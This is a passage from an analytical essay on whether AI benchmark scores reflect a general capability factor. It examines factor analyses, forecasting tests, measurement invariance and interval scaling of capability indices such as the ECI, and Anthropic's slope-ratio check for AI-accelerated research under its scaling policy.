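| Factor model with curves | Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is "illusory". The middle row contradicts this, because the dominant factor had already split when he transformed the scores, before he added size. Something general may also still remain after the split, because his models allow the factors to correlate, and all three large factors in the final model rise with size.

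Adding size improved two measures that reward good fit and penalise complexity, though it made the overall fit slightly worse. Kearns also hid each subtask in turn, used the other 18 to estimate capabilities, and predicted the hidden scores of the top-scoring 20% of AI models. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for five principal components and 3.56 for size alone. His method beat the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The poor result for size is more informative, because size should have predicted nearly as well if the factors were only stand-ins for it. However, this compares one number with five.

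### Scale as a rival or a cause

A realist should also expect the correlations to drop after an adjustment for model size. If larger AI models are more capable because they are larger, size is one of the trait's causes, and removing its effect removes part of the trait. Similarly, adjusting for childhood nutrition would weaken the correlation between people's arm and leg lengths, but this wouldn't show that people don't differ in overall body size.

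The three-benchmark example shows how large the drop could be. Suppose one trait really does cause the scores, and model size correlates 0.7 with it, close to the figure implied by Kearns's data for his dominant factor. Size then correlates 0.63 with mathematics and 0.56 with science. Removing its effect lowers the correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.72 to

(0.72 − 0.63 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.63²)(1 − 0.56²)) = 0.57

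That is a drop of 0.15, close to the 0.16 that Kearns found, so his result is compatible with a real trait. It is equally compatible with larger AI models having more of Thomson's small skills.

Model size is an alternative explanation to the trait only if it raises the scores by separate routes. If size works through one trait alone, its correlation with each benchmark must be proportional to that benchmark's loading. Knowing a model's size should also not help predict its scores once its value on the trait is known. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it omits training data and computation, so some of the correlation that remained after Kearns's adjustment may still be due to scale.

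Kearns writes that his statistical model is purely observational, and he does not claim to have settled the question of causes. He suggests that future researchers intervene on the circuits inside AI models.

### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

Correlations can't distinguish these mechanisms, so Shalizi suggests looking for other kinds of evidence. In a later notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), he proposes a geometric test. If one factor determines the expected scores on three benchmarks, those scores lie on a straight line when plotted in three dimensions. If the scores depend on thousands of skills, they can lie anywhere. Researchers could approximate the expected scores by giving each AI model many versions of each benchmark and averaging the results. But points off the line would rule out a single trait only if everything else that affected the scores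 were luck. A realist who, like Spearman, also accepts stable narrow skills would expect points off the line too.

Training offers a more direct test. Suppose it raises an AI model's mathematics score by one standard deviation. The possible effects in the three-benchmark example are:

| What the training changes | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A single trait | +0.89 | +0.78 |
| Only knowledge specific to mathematics | 0 | 0 |
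| All the small skills that mathematics uses, equally | +0.72 | +0.63 |
| Only small skills that science and coding don't use | 0 | 0 |

A single experiment of this kind could easily be inconclusive. Both accounts are compatible with no transfer. They are also compatible with gains of 0.72 and 0.63, because a realist can say that 81% of the improvement in mathematics came from the trait and the rest from specific knowledge.

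Researchers could learn more from several narrower experiments, training copies of one AI model on different kinds of material, such as algebra, logic puzzles or chess, with no science or coding in any of them. If all transfer goes through one trait, science and coding should always improve in the ratio of their loadings, 8 to 7. If algebra mainly helped coding and logic mainly helped science, one trait could not explain the transfer by itself. Thomson's account allows such differences, because each kind of training would improve a different set of skills.

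The same reasoning applies to scale. Researchers could make one copy of a model larger and train another for longer on the same data. If size and longer training both raised scores only through the trait, they would produce the same pattern of gains across benchmarks, differing only in amount. Researchers could also disable part of a trained model. Damage to the trait's mechanism should lower every benchmark score in proportion to that benchmark's loading on the general factor.

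If mutualism is right, an improvement in mathematics should help other abilities only as the AI model continues to learn, and abilities should correlate more strongly later in training than at the start. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism in people on the grounds that *g* is stable from age three, though van der Maas and Kan have disputed his argument. Researchers could check these predictions more easily in AI, by training many models on different mixtures of data and testing saved copies from each stage. Weak transfer would not refute mutualism, because a few weak links between abilities are enough to make all the correlations positive, as van der Maas and colleagues point out.

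## How well does one factor predict scores it has not seen?

An instrumentalist can judge a general capability factor by its forecasts alone, without taking a position on the mechanisms behind it. The test is how well one number predicts scores that were not used to compute it, and whether several numbers would predict them better. Zhu compared one number with several using the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs the same benchmarks on every AI model.

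### Four hypotheses and their results

On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores and used 12 benchmarks. Four of these are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (banking workflows) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require tools). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

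Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before capturing the data. The second hypothesis has two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | It holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| 2a. The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | 50.5%, met |
| 2b. Adjusting for date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
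| 3. Economic benchmarks have a factor of their own | The analysis retains a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | None, not met |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods |

According to Zhu's file records, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes. Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards, so readers have to rely partly on Zhu's word for the timing.

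Zhu took the 74.5% from a three-factor solution because a single factor would by definition account for all the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share). The figure rises to 90.2% with one row per base model and to 94.5% with ranks instead of scores.

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed the distances from the line. Kearns had adjusted for model size in a similar way. If the factor were only a time trend, its share would collapse. It fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means little in any case, because Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns and left it unchanged to keep to the plan.

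Krakauer found a similar pattern in an older set of 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing a linear time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. The scores correlate partly because newer models do better on most benchmarks, and partly because a model that scores above the trend for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

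### Forecasting a hidden benchmark

To test the fourth hypothesis, Zhu took each economic benchmark in turn as the target and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. Zhu used four groups to estimate how the target's scores relate to those on the other 11 benchmarks, then predicted the target's scores in the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for each group, re-estimating the factors each time so that the hidden scores did not influence the predictions.

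| Information used for the forecast | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.74 | 46% |
| Plain average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.47 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.43 | 81% |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 0.44 | 80% |

The plain average predicts unseen scores very well for such a simple method, but three factors do slightly better. They lower the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that the average leaves. The gain is clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. The gain grows with the number of factors, from 0.021 with two to 0.059 with five.

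The gain has little to do with economic work itself. The same method also lowered the error on the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu adjusted for date and extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded on one of them, but so did a harder version of Terminal-Bench and a test of broad knowledge, which Zhu had not classed as economic.

This is a fairly easy test of forecasting. The predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. The training data also included most other models' scores on the target benchmark. Because each group was forecast in turn, the training data for most forecasts included newer models. The results therefore show how well an index fills in missing scores in a table, and are weaker evidence of how well it would predict the scores of the next generation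 of models.

### Why the "first factor" did so badly

Zhu also tried to forecast from the first of the three factors alone. It explained only 11% of the variance, far less than release timing and scale. Because this figure comes from a three-factor model rather than a one-factor model, it is weaker evidence against a general factor than it may seem.

Zhu rotated the three factors, re-expressing them so that each benchmark loads mainly on one. Rotation divides general capability among factors that correlate strongly. In the date-adjusted scores, two of the three pairs correlate at 0.67 and 0.72. The formula Zhu used to score models for the forecasts then removes most of what each factor shares with the other two.

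For example, suppose two factors, A and B, each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.7, and a benchmark score is simply A + B. Factor A alone explains 85% of the variance in that score, but the part of A uncorrelated with B, A − 0.7B, explains only 15%. Zhu's 11% is about what one would expect from such a remainder. It doesn't measure how well a factor would have done if it had been the only one estimated. The plain average is the closest stand-in for that.

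The same scoring formula may also explain why the result depended on the regression method. Zhu's main comparison used ridge regression, a linear method, and a second linear method agreed with it. With two methods built from decision trees, the result reversed, and three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. A linear method can add the three factor values back together and so recover general capability. A tree splits the data at a cut-off on one value at a time, so it needs many cuts to approximate a sum, and 96 configurations are too few to allow many.

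If that is right, the reversal comes mostly from how the methods handle their inputs. The tree methods were also somewhat less accurate than ridge regression when they used the plain average. Still, Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, and someone who had chosen trees in advance would have reported that a single number predicts better.

### One factor by one test, several by another

Zhu's third hypothesis failed because parallel analysis, a standard rule, retained only one factor. The rule keeps a component only if its eigenvalue, the variance it captures in units of one benchmark's variance, is larger than random data of the same size would produce. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

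This rule makes it hard for a second factor to qualify when the first is very strong. The 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9.53 leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of 0.22 each. The second eigenvalue is four times that average. Random data have no dominant component, which leaves much more variance for the second. Another common criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, gives four factors for the same data.

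The same 96 configurations support either one factor or several, depending on the test. According to Zhu, the results differ because parallel analysis tests whether a second factor is large, while a held-out forecast can reveal one that is small but useful. Zhu recommends running both tests and stating which one a benchmark has passed.

Until people do that, realists can pick parallel analysis as evidence for a single trait, and critics can pick the better forecasts from several factors as evidence against it. Neither result is strong evidence alone. The better forecasts don't refute a general trait, because most realists, like Spearman, expect narrower abilities as well. Part of the gain could arise even if there were only one factor, because a plain average gives a noisy benchmark as much weight as an accurate one, and a regression on several factors can correct for this. The forecasts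 from several factors have not been compared with those from a properly weighted one-factor score.

Instrumentalists have less freedom because they judge by predictions. On Zhu's evidence, they should use several numbers when a gain of four percentage points in explained variance matters, but can reasonably use a single number for a rough ranking.

### Whether the factor lasts

A factor that summarises this year's models may not summarise next year's. To check for this, Krakauer divided models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis on each. The analyses used four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics and coding.

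| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of G. In his account, the general factor was strongest while every developer was relying on larger models and more data. It weakened as developers began to specialise, most visibly with models that reason at length before answering.

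The samples are too small to support that account. Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four benchmarks, the basis for the 64% figure, are too few for a statistical test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it compares eight models with seven. Krakauer shows that the first component in each period is stronger than chance would produce, but this doesn't show that the two periods differ.

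When Krakauer pooled all the models in one analysis, adding them in order of release, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. This share is high partly because the pool mixes weak old models with strong new ones.

Krakauer relies more on a change in the component's direction, meaning the relative weights it gives to the benchmarks. On a set of five benchmarks, adding the model DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, and he concludes that the meaning of general intelligence had changed. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are almost the same. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set turned the component by 5.6 degrees, which looks more like the effect of one unusual model in a sample of 19 than the start of a new era.

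### What has to stay the same

Even a well-supported fall in the first component's share wouldn't show that the benchmarks had begun to measure something else. For that, psychometricians check measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if test-takers with the same value on the trait have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to. In a one-factor model with unstandardised scores,

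score*ᵢ* = intercept*ᵢ* + slope*ᵢ* × trait + remainder*ᵢ*

each benchmark's intercept and slope must be the same in both groups. The strictest version also requires the remainders to have the same spread.

Correlations between benchmarks can fall a long way while all of this holds. Suppose one trait causes the scores on four equally good benchmarks, and the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. In the next period the models are more alike, and their spread on the trait is only 57% of what it was. Influences other than the trait then account for more of the differences between models' scores, so the first component's share falls to 80%, which is Krakauer's figure, even though every benchmark responds to the trait as before. Something like this may have happened on Krakauer's five benchmarks, because average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores bunch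 together as they approach the maximum.

Invariance can also fail without any change in the correlations. Suppose developers start training heavily on code, and every new model gains ten points on the coding benchmark beyond what its general capability would give it. The correlations between benchmarks stay the same among the new models. But a new model outscores an old one on coding even when their general capability is equal, and an index that includes the coding benchmark counts the difference as general progress.

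Realists need invariance to say that 2026 models have more of the same attribute than 2023 models. Without it, the two sets of scores could reflect different attributes under one name. Instrumentalists don't mind what the attribute is, but predictions from a formula fitted to older models will be consistently too high or too low if the intercepts or slopes have shifted. The ECI is vulnerable to such shifts because it gives each benchmark the same difficulty and slope for old and new models. Analysts could check for them by estimating the difficulties separately from older and newer models and comparing the results.

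Changing the population of models can also change the number of factors. The ADeLe Team, which has built an alternative to factor analysis, points out that factor analysis detects only differences between models. If every model in a generation has an ability, or none does, the ability produces no variance and therefore no factor. The team attributes the conflicting factor counts in the literature to changing populations and narrow sets of benchmarks. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 language models, and that Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60. Zhu adds that the count depends as much on the rule for retaining factors as on the data.

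How well one factor predicts new scores also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* describes three tests adapted from clinical use, which cover abstract patterns, spatial search and switching between rules. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor also covers tasks quite unlike exam questions and coding. The picture version of the pattern test correlated only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, even the 0.86 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Still, the low correlation for picture puzzles suggests that a mostly text-based index may be a poor guide to how well a model interprets images.

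### Eighteen scales fixed in advance

One way to avoid depending on the population is to choose the dimensions before looking at any model's scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as a question's length.

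They wrote a rubric for each scale, which runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the school word problems in GSM8K, which typically demand level 2, and 13.3% of a set of hard olympiad problems, where several demands reach 4 or 5. The calculation uses only that model's own answers, so adding or removing other models doesn't change the result. But the levels themselves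 refer to how many people could solve a question, so the measure still depends partly on a human population.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to forecast its success on single questions. Each predictor used a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing by the predictor would score 0.50.

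| Questions to forecast | Accuracy of the predictor |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned on the question text did about as well. On unfamiliar tasks it scored 0.79, and a simpler predictor based on the words in the question scored 0.74. Both fell further behind on unfamiliar benchmarks. Few published forecasts of AI performance have been tested in a way this close to what users need.

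This does not count directly against a general factor, because the rival predictors read the question's text and none of them used a capability index such as the ECI. An index gives the same forecast for every question in a benchmark, so it would score 0.50 at telling those questions apart, however well it predicted the benchmark's average. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their predictors and observational scaling laws, which forecast new models' average scores on benchmarks already in the analysis. Their own predictors forecast how an already tested model will do on new questions, and need thousands of that model's answers to learn from, whereas the ECI needs four scores.

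Accurate forecasts do not show that models have 18 separate abilities. The predictors use the ratings of the questions, not the ability profiles, so their success supports the ratings. Zhou and colleagues also describe what would happen if a model's quantitative reasoning dropped from 4.5 to 1, which is a causal claim that only an experiment could test.

The 15 models go up to OpenAI's o1, which is old by late 2026, and the question set has few good items at the top level. Zhou and colleagues expect to extend the scales upwards. If the old levels keep their meaning after that, the scales will have passed a test that can't be applied to factors re-estimated for each new population.

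### An ECI with four axes

A four-axis version of the ECI, built in 2026, keeps the index's general method but gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers include AI models and groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

Most people do very well on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. In the ECI formula, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a single number cannot place people above a model on one benchmark and below it on another.

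The analysis produced four axes, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, using four axes gave more accurate predictions than using one, and the difference was about 30 times the margin of uncertainty.

The data alone did not determine those axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the analysis must estimate four abilities from about six scores per test-taker. At first, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. They agreed on one set only after the builders assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. No recent leading model has scores on the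 benchmarks that best define the legacy axis, so these models' positions on that axis come mostly from the assumptions.

Some of the four-axis version's advantage must come from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with AI models alone. Hiding scattered scores also favours a flexible method, because it can learn a model's profile from the remaining scores. The builders have not yet tested their forecasts on later releases.

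## Do distances on a capability scale mean anything?

To rank AI models, a scale only has to give better models higher numbers. Saying that progress has sped up compares one gain with another, so a gain of 5 points also has to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Statisticians call a scale that gives only order an ordinal scale, and one with equal steps an interval scale.

Suppose a developer releases four models at six-month intervals, and they score 10, 12, 14 and 18 on a capability index. The last step is twice as big as each earlier one, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. If someone relabels 18 as 16, every model keeps its rank, but the steps are equal and the acceleration disappears. Relabelling it as 15 would produce a slowdown. To claim that progress accelerated, an analyst needs a reason to prefer the original scores.

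The choice of zero point and units for the ECI doesn't affect how the steps compare in size. If we add 100 to every score, or multiply every score by 5, the last step is still twice as big as the others. But because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5, at 150, is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychometricians assume equal steps without testing for them. He considers it an empirical question whether an attribute such as intelligence is a quantity. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, so two rods laid end to end can match a third. People might be ordered by intelligence without the gaps between them having definite sizes. Michell complains that psychometricians fit models that treat the attribute as a quantity, and that most psychometricians don't recognise this as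 a hypothesis. The same objection applies to the ECI, because its formula subtracts a benchmark's difficulty from a model's capability and so assumes that both are quantities.

### How a curve creates the units

The ECI formula uses a logistic curve to turn capability into an expected score. Inverting the curve turns scores into distances. Statisticians use the logistic curve by convention, but could choose other S-shaped curves. The table shows the distances between four models that score 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% on one benchmark, with the first distance set to 1.

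| Curve | 20% to 50% | 50% to 80% | 80% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Lopsided, levelling off quickly near 100% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Lopsided, levelling off slowly near 100% | 1 | 1.35 | 1.75 |

If the models were released at equal intervals, the logistic curve would show progress speeding up slightly at the end, and the bell curve would show it slowing slightly. One of the lopsided curves would show a steady slowdown, and the other a steady acceleration. All four curves keep the models in the same order and fit these scores exactly.

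Real data leave less freedom in choosing the scale, because most models have scores on several benchmarks and the ECI uses the same shape of curve for all of them, varying only its position and steepness. If that shape were badly wrong, the forecast errors would show a pattern. But no theory implies that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. Analysts could instead assume only that a more capable model never has a lower expected score, as in Mokken scaling. They could then stretch one part of the scale, compress another, adjust each benchmark's curve to match, and get exactly the same forecasts. The scores would then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

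The choice of curve probably makes little difference to a chart covering many years. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so the chart would look much the same with ranks on the vertical axis. But this correlation does little to support measurements of speed, because how fast ranks rise depends on how often developers release models. Releasing ten small updates instead of one large one would raise the top rank by ten places instead of one, for the same overall improvement.

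Epoch AI is more confident, saying in its FAQ that the ECI scale is linear, that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and that changes in the trend's slope indicate faster or slower progress. This is right in one sense. If two benchmarks have the same slope and difficulties of 105 and 145, moving from 100 to 110 raises a model's score on the first as much as moving from 140 to 150 raises its score on the second. But this follows from the formula and isn't a finding about AI models.

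Because benchmarks differ in slope, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If every benchmark had the same slope, a given gain would multiply the odds by the same factor on all of them. Psychometricians call this case the Rasch model, and it allows a test of the kind Michell wants, one that uses only the order of scores.

Suppose model X does at least as well on benchmark 2 as model Y does on benchmark 1, and Y does at least as well on benchmark 3 as model Z does on benchmark 2. If scores depend only on capability minus difficulty, then

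- X − D₂ ≥ Y − D₁
- Y − D₃ ≥ Z − D₂

where each letter stands for a model's capability and each D for a benchmark's difficulty. Adding the two lines gives X − D₃ ≥ Z − D₁, so X must do at least as well on benchmark 3 as Z does on benchmark 1. A clear exception would count against the assumption that capability and difficulty are quantities. A set of benchmarks that passed many such tests would support equal steps in the odds of solving benchmark tasks. It would still be an open question whether those were equal steps in, say, mathematical ability.

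Even a scale with familiar units and a true zero has this problem. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the gain was about 1.3. Each doubling corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, so progress that follows a fairly straight line on the ECI grows roughly exponentially in minutes.

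### When the benchmarks change

New benchmarks can also distort the scale. The ECI scores of leading models began to rise faster around mid-2024. Models that reason at length before answering appeared around then and may have caused a real acceleration. But benchmark designers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks that suit such models best.

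Changing the mix of benchmarks could make an index accelerate even if models improve at a constant rate. Suppose models steadily gain 4 points a year in knowledge and 12 in reasoning. If three-quarters of the index's benchmarks test knowledge and the rest test reasoning, the index rises by 6 points a year. If designers then add enough reasoning benchmarks to reverse those proportions, it rises by 10 points a year.

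The evidence is consistent with something like this. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average, as they might if they tested what the newer models are best at. Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in three other measures, and found it in a mathematics index and time horizons but not in WeirdML. METR calculates time horizons from a set of very short tasks joined to a set of longer ones, and the faster trend begins near the join. Time horizons could therefore share the capability scale's distortion, so they may not be independent confirmation of the acceleration.

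The acceleration may still be real, since a leap in reasoning would also have prompted new reasoning benchmarks. Analysts could learn more by recalculating the index with the same mix of benchmark types before and after 2024.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

The meaning of a slope became a practical question in April 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI assistance roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The fear is a feedback loop in which AI models help build better ones.

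Anthropic had previously ruled this out by showing that its models failed certain research tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on nearly all of them. The model's *System Card* (2026) therefore introduced another check based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

The AECI applies the ECI formula to about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its own record-setting models over time. It chooses a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In the four-model example, a break at the third model gives slopes of 2 and 4, so the ratio is 2. After the relabelling, the ratio is 1. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

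Anthropic used the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. If general capability is not accelerating, AI can't be making it accelerate, and if it is accelerating, someone has to find out why. This reasoning requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains in capability, even when the ratio shows no acceleration. If the right numbers were 10, 12, 14 and 18 but the index returned 10, 12, 14 and 16, the check would miss that the last gain was twice as large as the earlier ones. The AECI is also least certain at the top, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

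Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It calls the ratio relatively stable, but says later in the card that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could strengthen or weaken Mythos Preview's result. It calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the result depends on particular benchmarks in Anthropic's collection, but not how a different collection or curve would change it.

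Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling in the pace of progress:

- **The known gains came from people.** Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public.
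- **The slope looks backwards.** Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
- **Productivity is not progress.** Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than double. Doubling it would take roughly ten times as much help.
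- **Early success stories shrank.** Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic followed these up, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought.

The second reason is the least reassuring, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one would probably speed it up more. The third relies on the staff's own estimates, which METR later suspected were too high, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. If they were, the model helped less than staff thought, which makes Anthropic's conclusion safer. All four reasons concern the cause of the bend, not the scale itself. Anthropic gave most weight to a separate observation from daily experience, that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Even so, it was less confident in its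 conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The outside commentary *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interpreted the jump as about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. It also considered two other explanations. Mythos Preview might simply be a larger kind of model trained with more computing power than usual, in which case the jump might be temporary. Or Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

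Outsiders can't easily check this, because the public and internal scales differ. Epoch AI's database page *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model an ECI of 157, while Anthropic has put the model's AECI at 154.1. Both organisations set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so Opus 4.7 is 27 points above it on the ECI and about 24 on the AECI.

### What the later models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card. In the Opus 4.7 card, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which equals about five months of progress at that rate. After adjusting for the line's rise over the nine days, these distances put Mythos Preview about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7, close to the 4.2 points Anthropic reported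 in the Opus 4.8 card.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 card, took the result as further evidence that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its extra size. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Later models provided a better test, because they should have risen further and further above the old trend line if Mythos Preview had started a self-reinforcing acceleration.

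| Model | AECI in its own card | 95% interval | AECI in the September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered inconsistent with compounding acceleration. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the line. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". By September, when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that shifted the trend upwards without making it steeper.

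That is a reasonable reading, but the measurements are too imprecise to establish it. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, or more than nine months of progress at the old rate. Differences between models are probably more certain than this suggests, because a change in the benchmarks tends to move several models together. Still, adding benchmarks and refitting the index lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, about seven weeks of progress. Comparing scores from different cards can also put models in the wrong order. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 in their own cards, but Mythos 5.1 is ahead in the September card, which compares them on one scale.

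Anthropic also had to decide which models count towards the slope, and its method includes only those that set a new high score. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, but its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error, and Anthropic left it out of the slope. The September card nevertheless calls Opus 5 "our previous frontier". The later part of the trend has so few models that decisions like this can change the ratio.

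In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its judgement doesn't require a scale of general capability, because people can argue about what a faster training run is worth without agreeing on what an AECI point means.

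### Judging an alarm and defending a measurement

An instrumentalist can treat the slope ratio as an alarm. Its usefulness then depends on how often it goes off before AI research speeds up and how often it goes off for nothing. One alarm is not enough to establish either rate. The April alarm correctly signalled an unusual model, but Anthropic found no sign that AI had doubled the pace of progress, and the models released by September did not continue the bend. To build a useful record, Anthropic would have to commit to the benchmarks, the breakpoint rule and the alarm threshold before seeing the next result.

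The instrumentalist can also choose between scales by how well they forecast, without asking which has truly equal steps. Extending a straight line through scores of 10, 12 and 14 gives 16 for the next model. Squaring the scores first and fitting a line to 100, 144 and 196 gives about 243, or 15.6 on the original scale. The two scales give different forecasts, which can be checked against later models. On this approach, "progress accelerated" means that models did better than a forecasting method with a good record had predicted.

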